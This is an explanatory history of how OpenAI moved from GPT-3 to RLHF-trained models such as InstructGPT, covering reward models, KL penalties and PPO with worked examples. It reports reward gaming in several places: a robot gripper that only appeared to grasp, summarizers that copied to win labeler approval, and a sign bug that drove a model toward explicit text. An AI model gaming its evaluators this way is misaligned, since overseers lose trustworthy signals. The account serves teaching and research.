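# From GPT-3 to WebGPT and ChatGPT: how human feedback and tool use were added to language models

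## GPT-3 in 2020: a model trained only to predict text

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text and can use those probabilities to write new text. GPT-3, which the company OpenAI presented in May 2020, was one of the largest of its time. OpenAI trained it only to predict how a text continues, and it could translate, answer trivia questions and write passable news stories. It was much less reliable at doing what a person asked. Over the next two and a half years, OpenAI trained models of this type on answers and ratings from people it paid, and in a project called WebGPT it connected one to a text-only web browser. ChatGPT, which the company released in November 2022, grew out of this work.

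### Predicting the next token

GPT-3 handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model outputs a probability for each token that could come next. To generate text, the software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. GPT-3 can take in at most 2,048 tokens at a time, roughly 1,400 words, and text outside that window doesn't affect the prediction.

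Training uses text that already exists, so there is always a correct next token to check against. For a text made up of tokens x₁ to x_T, the model's score is the log-likelihood:

log p(x₁, …, x_T) = Σ log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1})

The score is the sum, over every position, of the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the token that came next in the text. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to raise this sum. If the text reads "The capital of France is Paris" and the model assigned "Paris" a probability of 0.5, that position contributes ln 0.5 = −0.69. A probability of 0.9 would contribute −0.11, and a probability of 0.01 would contribute −4.61.

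A model gets the best average score under this rule when its probabilities match the frequencies in the data. If a phrase is followed by one word seven times in ten and by another three times in ten, the best prediction is 0.7 and 0.3. John Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT, made this point in Patel's interview *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, saying that the model ends up well calibrated because training maximizes log probability. He said the resulting model can generate content that resembles random web pages, in any number of personas. A helpful assistant is one of those personas, but the prediction objective doesn't favor it over the others.

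### GPT-3 and few-shot prompting

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model that used all of its parameters on every token. They trained it on 300 billion tokens, 60% of them from a filtered version of Common Crawl, a large public scrape of the web, and the rest from a second web collection, two collections of books and English Wikipedia. They drew more often on the sources they considered better, so training went through Wikipedia about 3.4 times but covered less than half of the Common Crawl text. They also trained seven smaller models, the smallest with 125 million parameters, to see how performance changed with size.

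Researchers had usually adapted a language model to a task by training it further on thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples of that task. Brown and colleagues asked whether a large enough model could instead pick up the task from its prompt, the text a user supplies for it to continue. In few-shot prompting, the prompt contains some solved examples, typically 10 to 100, followed by one unsolved case. For translation, it could contain English sentences with their French translations, then an English sentence alone. The model continues the pattern without any change to its parameters. One-shot prompting uses a single example, and zero-shot prompting gives only an instruction.

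One of the tests, LAMBADA, consists of passages with the last word missing, chosen so that a reader needs the whole passage to supply it. GPT-3 got 76.2% right with no examples in the prompt (zero-shot), compared with a previous record of 68.0%. Some of its errors were due to the format. An unfinished passage doesn't indicate that exactly one word should follow, so a language model also gives probability to longer continuations that would be good text. When Brown and colleagues put solved fill-in-the-blank examples in the prompt, accuracy rose to 86.4%. With a single example, accuracy was only 72.5%, lower than with none, perhaps because one example is too few to establish the pattern. The researchers noted that a significant minority of the test passages appeared in GPT-3's training data, but their analysis suggested that this barely affected the score.

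On TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% zero-shot and 71.2% few-shot. The few-shot score beat those of earlier models that also answered from their parameters alone, including ones trained further on question answering. Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learns a task from the examples in a prompt or recognizes one it already met in training. The LAMBADA result suggests that at least some of the gain may come just from the examples narrowing down what kind of text the model is continuing.

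### When a request leads to more requests

Ordinary users do not want to write thirty solved examples before asking a question. Without them, GPT-3 continued a request as it would any other text, and the most likely continuation is not always a response that fulfills the request. In a sample from OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the prompt asks GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 replied with a list of similar requests, to explain gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution to a six-year-old. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, told Axios in *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that the model was trying to guess a pattern, as if the request were text on a random web page. The output is a reasonable continuation of such a page, since the request could easily come from a list of writing exercises.

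The same thing happens with questions about code. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-3 a short program that computes binomial coefficients and the question "What is the purpose of the list C in the code below?" GPT-3 produced four multiple-choice options, A to D, without choosing one. Each option proposed that the list stores the value of one of its own entries. The prompt looks like an exam question, and on an exam the answer options come next. InstructGPT, OpenAI's version of GPT-3 trained on human feedback, gave a two-sentence explanation, which Ouyang and colleagues admitted was not quite correct.

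They had chosen the prompt to illustrate the point but did not select among the outputs, and they reported that GPT-3 answers this question about half the time. The sample therefore shows that whether a user got an answer was a matter of chance, not that GPT-3 was unable to give one. In another of their samples, the prompt asked in French for a short story about a frog who travels in time to ancient Greece, and GPT-3 continued with three more story assignments, none of which mentions a frog. Brown and colleagues had run into the same problem in 2020. When they supplied the opening sentence of a news article, GPT-3 often continued it as if it were a tweet, with replies and follow-up tweets. They got articles reliably only after putting three complete ones in the prompt.

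Users could partly get around this by writing prompts that an answer would naturally continue, for instance by putting "Q:" before the question and "A:" after it. This put the work on the user and didn't remove the underlying mismatch. Ouyang and colleagues described the mismatch as the difference between the objective of predicting the next token on a web page and that of following the user's instructions "helpfully and safely".

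Brown and colleagues had already recognized much of this. They wrote that their objective "weights every token equally" and does not account for which predictions matter most. In a sentence about a medicine, for example, the token that gives the dose counts as much as the token for "the". They added that a useful system such as a virtual assistant might be better thought of as taking actions toward a goal than as making predictions, and they expected that scaling up prediction alone would eventually hit limits. Their suggested remedies included learning the objective from humans and fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, which is close to what OpenAI later did.

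### The vocabulary of later training

GPT-3, as Brown and colleagues trained it, is a base model, meaning that it was trained only to predict text. Post-training is everything developers do to a base model afterward to shape its behavior. Most of it is fine-tuning, which continues the training on a smaller, more deliberately chosen dataset. Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, so its effects last from one prompt to the next, whereas a few-shot prompt affects only the response to that prompt.

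The question about the list C can serve to explain the other terms. A labeler, a person paid to write or judge answers, might write that the list holds one row of Pascal's triangle, which the loop updates in place. The question together with this answer is a demonstration. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce many such demonstrations, and it can use the same log-likelihood score as before. The difference lies in the text, which is now an answer that somebody wrote because it was the right thing to say. (Brown and colleagues also use the word "demonstrations" for the solved examples in a prompt, but those leave the parameters alone.)

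Writing a good answer takes time, and recognizing one is often easier. In a comparison, a labeler reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. Most labelers would presumably prefer even a clumsy explanation to the four lettered options in list C.

To learn from judgments like these, a model needs a reward, a number that scores its answer. Training produces far too many answers for people to score them all, so researchers train a second model, the reward model, to predict from the comparisons which answers people will prefer. They use its output as the reward.

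The word "policy" comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trying things and receiving rewards. A policy is the model being trained, viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output. For the list C, GPT-3 is a policy that puts roughly half of its probability on answers and the rest on other continuations. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts probability toward the ones that scored well. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model only to match text that a person has written, whereas RLHF can reward the model's own answer, even one that no labeler would have thought to write.

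This kind of training need not add much knowledge. When OpenAI announced InstructGPT, it suggested that the process "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out by prompting. It argued that the procedure was limited in how much new ability it could teach because it used less than 2% of the computing power and data of the original training. A base model that answers the question about the list C half the time fits that account well.

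### What GPT-3 lacked

GPT-3's training left it with two shortcomings, which later work addressed first separately and then together. One was that the training did not favor useful text over less useful text that was equally probable. Training on demonstrations and comparisons addresses this directly.

GPT-3 also could not look anything up. It could use only its parameters and its prompt, a setting researchers call closed-book. The Common Crawl text in its training data came from 2016 to 2019, so later events were largely missing, and the model might not have learned rare facts well enough to recall them. In tests with short news articles, people distinguished GPT-3's from real ones only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Brown and colleagues noted that factual errors could still reveal that the model had written an article, because it had no access to the events behind the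 headline it was given.

GPT-3's question-answering results suggest how much access to documents helped, though they do not isolate its effect. On Natural Questions, a test that leans toward fine-grained facts from Wikipedia, few-shot GPT-3 scored 29.9%. RAG, a system that retrieved passages from an index of 21 million documents before answering, scored 44.5%. Some of the difference came from RAG's fine-tuning on the task, since a fine-tuned model without retrieval reached 36.6%. On TriviaQA, GPT-3 scored 71.2%, ahead of RAG's 68.0%. Retrieval seems to have helped most where the facts were obscure. OpenAI said it built WebGPT because GPT-3 tended to "hallucinate", or make up plausible falsehoods, on tasks that required obscure knowledge of the world.

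Training on human preferences does not by itself teach a model facts it lacks, and a labeler who cannot check a claim may well reward a made-up one that sounds confident. A browser alone would not have helped GPT-3 much either, because a base model has no particular tendency to issue search commands and then write an answer from the results. WebGPT learned to do this from human demonstrations.

### Chronology, 2020 to 2022

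- **May 28, 2020.** Brown and colleagues presented GPT-3.
- **September 2, 2020.** Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, reported training language models to summarize Reddit posts with a reward model learned from human comparisons.
- **December 2021.** OpenAI published WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned to search the web, collect quotations and answer questions with references.
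- **January 27, 2022.** OpenAI announced InstructGPT and made it the default on its API, the service through which customers use its models. Earlier versions had been in beta there since January 2021. OpenAI posted the paper by Ouyang and colleagues on its site the same day, as Axios reported, and added it to a public preprint server in March 2022.
- **November 30, 2022.** OpenAI released ChatGPT. OpenAI (2022) described it as a sibling of InstructGPT, fine-tuned from a model in the newer GPT-3.5 series with the same methods and a slightly different way of collecting data.

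## Summarization in 2019 and 2020: a reward model learned from human comparisons

By the time GPT-3 appeared, OpenAI already had a way to train models on human judgments that came from work on simulated robots and video games. Reinforcement learning needs a reward. A game's score can serve as one, but nobody has a formula for scoring a simulated robot's backflip or a summary.

### Robots and Atari games trained from comparisons

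Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) learned the reward from human judgments instead, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Their method runs three processes at once. The policy acts in a simulator, and reinforcement learning adjusts it to collect as much reward as possible, as predicted by a reward model. A person compares pairs of one- to two-second video clips of the policy's behavior and marks the better clip, calls them equal or declines to compare them. The reward model trains on all the judgments so far.

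Each judgment took the contractors three to five seconds. On eight simulated robotics tasks, a policy trained with 700 comparisons did nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. The seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons, the policy learned a good deal on most of them, but it never got past the first level of Q*bert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing to watch. In the racing game Enduro, training on human feedback beat training on the real score. A policy that starts with random moves seldom passes another car, so it seldom scores, but the contractors gave credit for any progress toward passing one.

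The researchers also trained behaviors that had no reward function. They used 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, to teach a simulated robot to do repeated backflips and land upright. People can recognize a backflip even though they could not easily demonstrate one with the robot's body.

Two failures from this work are relevant to the later language models. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played endless volleys. People had to keep making new comparisons as the policy's behavior changed. The second failure arose because the reward model learns what people approve of, which can differ from what they want. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object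 but instead put its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it only looked as if it were grasping to the person judging it.

### Turning comparisons into a reward

To get from choices to numbers, Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. If two answers have rewards r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

P(1 preferred to 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

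where σ, the sigmoid function, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Chess ratings work in a similar way: the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins. The reward model's loss on a comparison, which training tries to reduce, is the negative logarithm of the probability that it gave to the labeler's actual choice:

loss = −log σ(r_preferred − r_other)

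Suppose the reward model scores one answer 1 point above another. It then predicts a 73% chance that a labeler will choose the higher-scoring answer. If the labeler does, the loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31. If the labeler chooses the other answer, the loss is −ln 0.27 = 1.31. Training changes the two scores in either case, but the slope of the loss with respect to the gap between them is almost three times as steep when the labeler chooses the lower-scoring answer (0.73 against 0.27).

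The loss depends only on the difference between two rewards, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and Stiennon and colleagues set it so that the human-written summaries in their dataset scored 0 on average. If labelers choose the first of two summaries 73 times in 100, the loss is lowest when the gap between their rewards is 1. The gap measures how consistently people prefer one summary to the other, so a tiny improvement that everybody notices can produce a larger gap than a major one that people disagree about.

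Christiano and colleagues found that people compared clips much more consistently than they scored them, although a grade from 1 to 10 can carry more information than a choice between two answers. In tests with simulated judgments, learning from comparisons also worked much better than learning from total scores on the robotics tasks, but neither was consistently better on Atari.

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues tried having labelers rate texts from 1 to 10, but abandoned the method. Two careful labelers could agree on which texts were better and still use different parts of the scale. Many scores fell on a few values such as 7 and 8, so a careless labeler who always gave one of those could slip past the quality checks. Scores also drifted during training, because labelers adjusted their standards as the model's writing changed.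 Comparing two texts avoids these problems, although it doesn't show whether both were bad. OpenAI later had labelers rank several answers at once, which produced more data each time a labeler read a prompt.

### Keeping the policy near its starting point

Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor. When the method is applied to text, the policy can find strings of words that score well but that nobody would write. In one test, they rewarded GPT-2 for continuing book passages in ways that a product-review classifier would rate as positive. Without any restraint, the model produced strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

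They prevented this with a KL penalty. For a prompt x and an answer y, the policy π receives not the reward model's score r but

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here π₀ is the model from which training started, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If an answer is more probable under the policy than under π₀, the logarithm is positive and the reward falls. The average of this logarithm over the policy's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The penalty discourages text unlike the reward model's training data, because the reward model's scores for such text are unreliable. It also keeps the policy from putting all its probability on a single answer.

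The best policy under this rule has a simple form:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Each answer keeps its starting probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, and Z(x) is the total that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the optimum, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives r = β log(π*/π₀) + β log Z. Substituting this into R cancels π₀ and leaves

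R(x, y) = β log Z(x) − β log [π(y|x) / π*(y|x)]

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second, averaged over the policy's answers, is β times the KL divergence between π and π*. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the average reward is highest when π equals π*.

For example, a prompt might have two possible answers, to which the starting model gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the reward model gives scores of 0 and 1. With β = 0.5, the first answer has a weight of 0.9 × e⁰ = 0.9, and the second has a weight of 0.1 × e² ≈ 0.74. Dividing by the total gives probabilities of about 0.55 and 0.45. The answer people prefer is now almost as likely as the other, which stays slightly ahead because the starting model favored it. With β = 0.1, the second answer's weight is 0.1 × e¹⁰ ≈ 2,203, and its probability rises above 99.9%.

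Training only approaches this optimum. Ziegler and colleagues could estimate the optimum in the test with the review classifier, and their policy was still well short of it after generating two million continuations in training.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) later used the formula in reverse. If a policy is optimal for some reward, that reward can be computed from the policy's probabilities, up to the term β log Z(x). This term is the same for two answers to one prompt, so it cancels out of the difference r₁ − r₂ in the preference formula. Developers can then train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits this with making training simpler and more stable. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still bases its account of the method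 on the same preference loss and KL-penalized reward.

### GPT-2 summarizers that learned to copy

Ziegler and colleagues had labelers choose the best of four texts and extended the preference loss from two options to four. This worked with little data for simple matters of style. After 5,000 such choices, labelers preferred the trained model's continuations to those of the original GPT-2 88% of the time for cheerful text and 86% of the time for vivid description.

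Summarization used 60,000 human comparisons. The team trained one model on Reddit posts and another on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and both learned mainly to copy. The Reddit model copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time, and the news model did so 98% of the time. The researchers called the models "smart copiers" because their copying was selective and usually skipped openings such as "hi" or "hello".

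The advantage of copying was accuracy. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each model, 26 of the Reddit model's and 29 of the news model's contained only statements that the source supported. For GPT-2 models fine-tuned on human-written summaries, the figures were 8 for Reddit and 19 for news. Those models paraphrased more, but they often swapped names or merged sentences into something false. The researchers had told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but had not asked them to penalize copying, so a model that copied did well by the standard it was trained on.

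This is only part of the explanation. Labelers also preferred the copied summaries to the human-written ones, for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles, and they liked the first three sentences of the source even better. The researchers thought the human-written summaries captured the overall message better. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) suggests that labelers wanted to work fast and followed the rule "if the summary copies, then select it". Checking whether a sentence appears in the source is much faster than checking whether a paraphrase is true. As with the robot's gripper, the policy learned to pass the check that people actually made, in this case by copying.

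This was hard to catch because labelers judged new samples while training was running. A sample was typically labeled about half an hour after it was generated, and the team often discovered problems with label quality only after a run had ended.

A bug in the code flipped the sign of the whole reward R. This alone would have turned the KL penalty into a bonus for drifting away from natural text, and the model would normally have produced gibberish. But the bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty itself, so the two flips cancelled for that term. The policy kept writing fluent text while training pushed it toward whatever labelers rated lowest. Labelers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only after it had finished.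 They suggested that any labeler should be able to halt a training run, as workers on a Toyota assembly line can stop the line.

### Reddit posts and 64,832 comparisons

Stiennon and colleagues, whose team overlapped with the earlier one, kept the method but changed how they worked with labelers. They collected comparisons in large batches and retrained between batches. According to OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, they hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour rather than by the summary, which removed one reason to rush. Labelers went through paid training, asked questions in a shared chat room and sometimes discussed disagreements with the researchers on video calls. Before comparing two summaries, labelers wrote down what they thought each one meant without having seen the post, which exposed ambiguities that someone who had read it might miss.

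On one set of comparisons, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with each other (73%). Random choices would agree half the time, so these rates also show how much the judgments depended on taste.

The data came from about three million Reddit posts whose writers had added a short summary marked "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). The researchers removed duplicates, posts on certain topics, and forums that a general reader would not understand, and kept 123,169 posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. About two thirds of these posts were about relationships. The models were built like GPT-3 and had 1.3 billion or 6.7 billion parameters.

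The researchers first trained a model with SFT on the Reddit users' summaries. This model produced summaries for labelers to compare and was the starting point for the reward model and the policy. The researchers made the reward model by adding an output layer that gives a single number for a post and a summary, then training it with the preference loss above. They then trained the policy against the reward model, had labelers compare summaries from the new policies as well, and repeated the process as the data grew. The full dataset contained 64,832 comparisons.

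Reinforcement learning could use more posts than SFT because it needs no human-written summaries. The researchers also included posts whose own summaries were too short, too long or otherwise unsuitable, for a total of 287,790 posts.

### PPO, step by step

Like Ziegler and colleagues, Stiennon and colleagues trained the policy with PPO. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues had developed this algorithm on simulated robots and Atari games (*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, 2017). In summarization, each token the policy writes is one action.

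The cycle starts with the policy sampling summaries for a batch of posts, 512 at a time for the smaller model, while the software records the probability the policy gave each token. The reward model then scores each finished summary, and the software subtracts the KL penalty from the score.

Some posts are easier to summarize than others, so a summary's score has to be compared with the score expected for that post. Another network, the value function, predicts the final reward from the post and the words written so far. A token's advantage is an estimate of how much better the result was than the value function had predicted before that token. Suppose the prediction is 0.4 before the policy writes a token and 0.7 after it. Ignoring the KL penalty, that token gets an immediate credit of 0.3. Later changes in the prediction are added with shrinking weights (0.95 for the next token, 0.95² for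 the one after, and so on), and at the last token the actual reward replaces the prediction. Training is meant to make tokens with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

The last step is the update. The summaries are expensive to produce, so PPO passes over the same batch several times, four in this case. But they came from the policy as it was before the update, and the further the policy moves, the less they reveal about it. PPO deals with this by clipping. Let q be a token's new probability divided by its old one, and A its advantage. The algorithm maximizes the average of

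min( q · A, clip(q, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where clip replaces any q outside the range with the nearest limit. With ε = 0.2, take a token that had a probability of 0.10. If its advantage is positive, raising the probability to 0.12 improves the objective, and raising it further brings no more gain. If the advantage is negative, the gain stops at 0.08. The minimum makes the rule one-sided. If an update lowers the probability of a good token to 0.05, the whole loss counts, so training still has a reason to undo the mistake. After the update, the new policy writes the next batch. Stiennon and colleagues continued for a million summaries.

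Schulman and colleagues tested the effect of clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result 1. With clipping at ε = 0.2, the average score was 0.82. Without clipping or any other limit, it was −0.39, worse than random, mainly because of a very bad result on one task. The clipped objective is still the usual starting point, even for *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026), which aims to remove the clipping.

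Clipping limits how far each update can move the policy from the previous one, but many small updates can still add up to a large change. The KL penalty grows with the policy's total distance from the starting model. In the main runs the penalty's coefficient, β, was 0.05, and the 6.7-billion-parameter policy ended at a KL divergence of 14. This means that, as a geometric average, the policy gave its own summaries about a million times the probability that the starting model gave them. Spread over 48 tokens, this is a factor of only about 1.3 per token.

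### How the summaries compared

In the main test, labelers compared each model's summaries with those written by the Reddit users. The 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on feedback won 61% of these comparisons. A model about ten times as large, trained with SFT only to imitate the Reddit summaries, won 43%. The 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model won about 70%.

As an example, the researchers chose a short post by a 20-year-old man who is nervous about a first date at the beach. His own summary mentions a three-year relationship, which makes the situation harder to follow. The SFT model's summary is clear but includes only that he has a date with a girl he met a few days ago and wants to know what to bring. The feedback model's summary adds that this is his first date ever, that they will cycle there and that he is nervous and excited.

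It is also longer, as the models' summaries generally were. Labelers tended to prefer longer summaries, and the models drifted toward the maximum length. To estimate how much of the models' success came from length, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicted labelers' choices from which system wrote each summary and the ratio of the lengths. For summaries of equal length, the larger model's estimated preference rate fell from 70% to about 65%. Length accounted for roughly a third of its lead over the SFT model of the same size.

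Labelers also rated summaries from 1 to 7. The larger feedback model got a perfect overall score 45% of the time, compared with 20% for its SFT counterpart and 23% for the human-written summaries. The biggest improvement was in coverage, meaning how much of the important information a summary included. Some summaries were still inaccurate.

The experiment does not show whether comparisons are a better use of people's time than demonstrations. The comparisons took thousands of hours of labelers' work, while the SFT models learned from summaries that Reddit users had written quickly and for free. The researchers could not afford to pay for an equal amount of careful writing to train on instead. Some of the gap between 61% and 43% could therefore be due to better data rather than to reinforcement learning. The larger policy also required a lot of computing, about 320 GPU-days (one GPU-day is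 one graphics processor running for a day).

### What the reward model had learned

Stiennon and colleagues tested the reward model separately from the policy. When they swapped the roles of the people in a summary, so that the wrong person left or apologized, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the original higher about 97% of the time. They also had labelers improve summaries with minimal edits. The reward model scored the edited version higher 83% of the time, and a separate group of people preferred it 84% of the time. The reward model had also learned the labelers' preference for longer summaries and exaggerated it. When the edits shortened a summary, the model scored the edited version higher only 63% of the time, while people preferred it 76% of the time.

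Researchers had long scored summaries automatically with ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a human-written one. On summaries from the SFT models, ROUGE agreed with labelers about 57% of the time. On summaries from the feedback model, this dropped to about 50%, no better than chance, while the reward model still agreed with labelers 62% of the time. Counting shared words can help separate bad summaries from passable ones but is of little use for choosing between two good ones.

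The reward model could also improve summaries without PPO. In best-of-n sampling, the SFT model writes n summaries and the software keeps the one with the highest score. Labelers found these summaries about as good as PPO's at the same average reward. This method needs no further training, but producing each summary takes n times as much computation. With either method, pushing the score too high made the summaries worse.

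### From Reddit to the news

The researchers then gave the Reddit-trained models articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, without any further training. On the scale from 1 to 7, labelers gave the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model an average of 5.25 and the Reddit SFT model of the same size 4.41. A third model, fine-tuned on human-written news summaries, got 5.40, but its summaries were about 70% longer. The feedback model had evidently learned something about summarizing that applied beyond Reddit posts. Its summaries were somewhat longer than the Reddit SFT model's, but judging by how the two models' ratings rose with length, this explains at most about half of the difference in their ratings.

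The puzzle from 2019 recurred with the news articles, where labelers gave the human-written summaries 5.54 and the first three sentences of the article 6.23. Stiennon and colleagues read a sample of 143 of these judgments. In 20 of them, the labeler had rated the opening sentences at least three points higher. Of those 20 human summaries, 13 left out a key point and 10 contained information that was not in the article. The dataset's summaries were highlights from the news sites, often written for readers who had already seen the headline. The researchers concluded that the labelers' judgments were reasonable. For the news articles, at least, some of the judgments that had looked hasty in 2019 may have been fair assessments of poor reference summaries.

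## InstructGPT: training GPT-3 to follow instructions

In the summarization experiments, the task was always to write a short summary. Customers of OpenAI's API wanted rap lyrics, shopping lists, sentiment labels for tweets and explanations of code, and the model had to infer from the prompt alone what kind of answer they wanted. Soon after OpenAI opened GPT-3 to customers, members of its alignment team suggested applying the summarization method to all of these requests. Ryan Lowe, one of the project's two leaders, said in Arize's *OpenAI on Reinforcement Learning With Human Feedback (RLHF)* that Paul Christiano, who then managed the team, wrote the original proposal. The project produced InstructGPT, in versions with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters.

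### Where the prompts came from

The researchers needed instructions to train the model on, but people rarely sent any to GPT-3. Someone looking for baby names, for example, might type a heading and two names and leave the third line blank. OpenAI therefore asked its labelers to write the first prompts. The labelers made up varied tasks of their own, wrote instructions with several solved examples, and wrote prompts based on the uses people had described when applying for API access.

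OpenAI trained the first beta version on demonstrations for these prompts. Most later prompts were instructions that customers then typed into the Playground, a web page for trying out models. They saw a notice that OpenAI might train on what they wrote. Ouyang and colleagues removed prompts that began alike, kept at most 200 per user and filtered personal information out of the training data. They divided the data by user, so the test prompts came from customers who had contributed no training prompts.

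| Training data | Prompts by labelers | Prompts by customers | Total | What labelers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | 12,725 | A demonstration |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | 33,207 | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers |
| PPO | 0 | 31,144 | 31,144 | Nothing |

The demonstrations covered fewer than 11,295 distinct instructions, because when a labeler wrote an instruction with several solved examples, the researchers turned it into several training prompts by choosing different sets of examples.

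Of the customers' prompts in the reward model's data, 45.6% asked for a piece of writing, such as a story or an advertisement. Another 12.4% were general questions, and 11.2% asked for ideas. Only 2.6% were questions about a text in the prompt, which is the format of many academic reading tests. At least 96% of all the data was in English.

### A demonstration and a ranking

In one prompt, a labeler defined serendipity as events happening by chance in a happy way and asked for a sentence using the word. GPT-3 responded with three more definitions, all wrong, and repeated the request after each one.

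The first step in training was to collect demonstrations written by labelers. In one, a labeler wrote that running into Margaret and meeting Tom through her was "a fortunate stroke of serendipity". Supervised fine-tuning made 16 passes through the full set of demonstrations. After one pass, the model was already getting worse at predicting demonstrations it had not trained on, which would normally be a reason to stop. But with more passes, its answers scored higher with both the reward model and human raters. There are many good sentences about serendipity, so how well a model predicts one labeler's exact words is a poor measure of how well it writes its own.

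Demonstrations are most useful when a model is still bad at a task. Lowe said that if a model writes terrible summaries, people learn little by ranking them, and it is better to show the model some good ones first. Comparisons allow finer adjustments once the answers are reasonable. Long Ouyang, the paper's first author, said in the same interview that demonstrations help at the start but RLHF does not strictly require them.

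In the second step, a labeler saw four to nine answers to the same prompt, most of them from the supervised models and some from earlier PPO policies. The labeler graded each answer from 1 to 7, answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice, and then ranked all the answers from best to worst, with ties allowed. Ranking several answers together is efficient because K answers give K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 6 for four answers and 36 for nine.

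The reward model's loss for a prompt is the preference loss from the summarization work, averaged over all these pairs:

loss = −[2 / (K(K − 1))] Σ log σ(r_preferred − r_other)

Suppose a labeler ranks four sentences about serendipity, and the reward model scores them 3, 2, 0 and 1, from the labeler's first choice to last. The model orders five of the six pairs correctly but swaps the last two sentences. The swapped pair contributes 1.31 to a total of 2.24, more than the other five pairs together, so training mostly pushes the model to correct that mistake. Dividing the total by six gives a loss of 0.37. Because of this division, a prompt with nine answers counts no more than a prompt with four.

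Ouyang and colleagues first shuffled the pairs of answers from all prompts into one dataset. With nine answers per prompt, each answer appeared in eight pairs, so one pass through the data could update the reward model on the same text eight times. The model overfit, adapting to those particular answers and becoming worse at judging new ones. The researchers solved this by keeping all the pairs from a prompt in a single batch element, so that they contributed to the same update. This also saved computing, because the model had to process each answer only once instead of once per pair.

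OpenAI used a 6-billion-parameter reward model for policies of all three sizes. A 175-billion-parameter model might have predicted labelers' choices better, but its training was less stable. This was also a problem for PPO, because the value function, the network that predicts an answer's final reward, starts as a copy of the reward model. Running two more networks of that size alongside the policy would also have taken a lot of compute. The smaller reward model correctly predicted 72.4% of its training labelers' choices on comparisons it had not seen. Two labelers agreed 72.6% of the time, so a larger model probably could not have done much better.

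### PPO and the alignment tax

The third step needed no labelers. The policy generated one answer to a prompt, the reward model scored it, and PPO updated the policy using that score minus a KL penalty (β = 0.02). The serendipity prompt would not have appeared in this step, because PPO used only customers' prompts. Over the run, the policy generated 256,000 answers, about eight per prompt.

When the researchers gave the finished 175-billion-parameter model the serendipity prompt, it defined the word again and then wrote a sentence about Lori, who moves to a new city and stumbles on the perfect job in marketing. This is what the prompt asked for, but it takes 55 words, while the labeler's answer took 14. Schulman, who helped with the reinforcement learning, said on the podcast TalkRL that he worried less about random disagreement among labelers than about consistent biases. His example was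 the preference for length, also seen with the summaries, which makes models wordy unless labelers are told to reward brevity.

Training on customers' requests made the model worse at some other things. Ouyang and colleagues call this an "alignment tax", a loss of ability that comes with making a model do what people want. They worried that a high tax would lead developers to choose models that are more capable but less well aligned. To reduce it, they mixed some of GPT-3's original training into PPO, in a variant called PPO-ptx. It maximizes

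average of [ r(x, y) − β log (π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)) ] + γ · average of log π(z)

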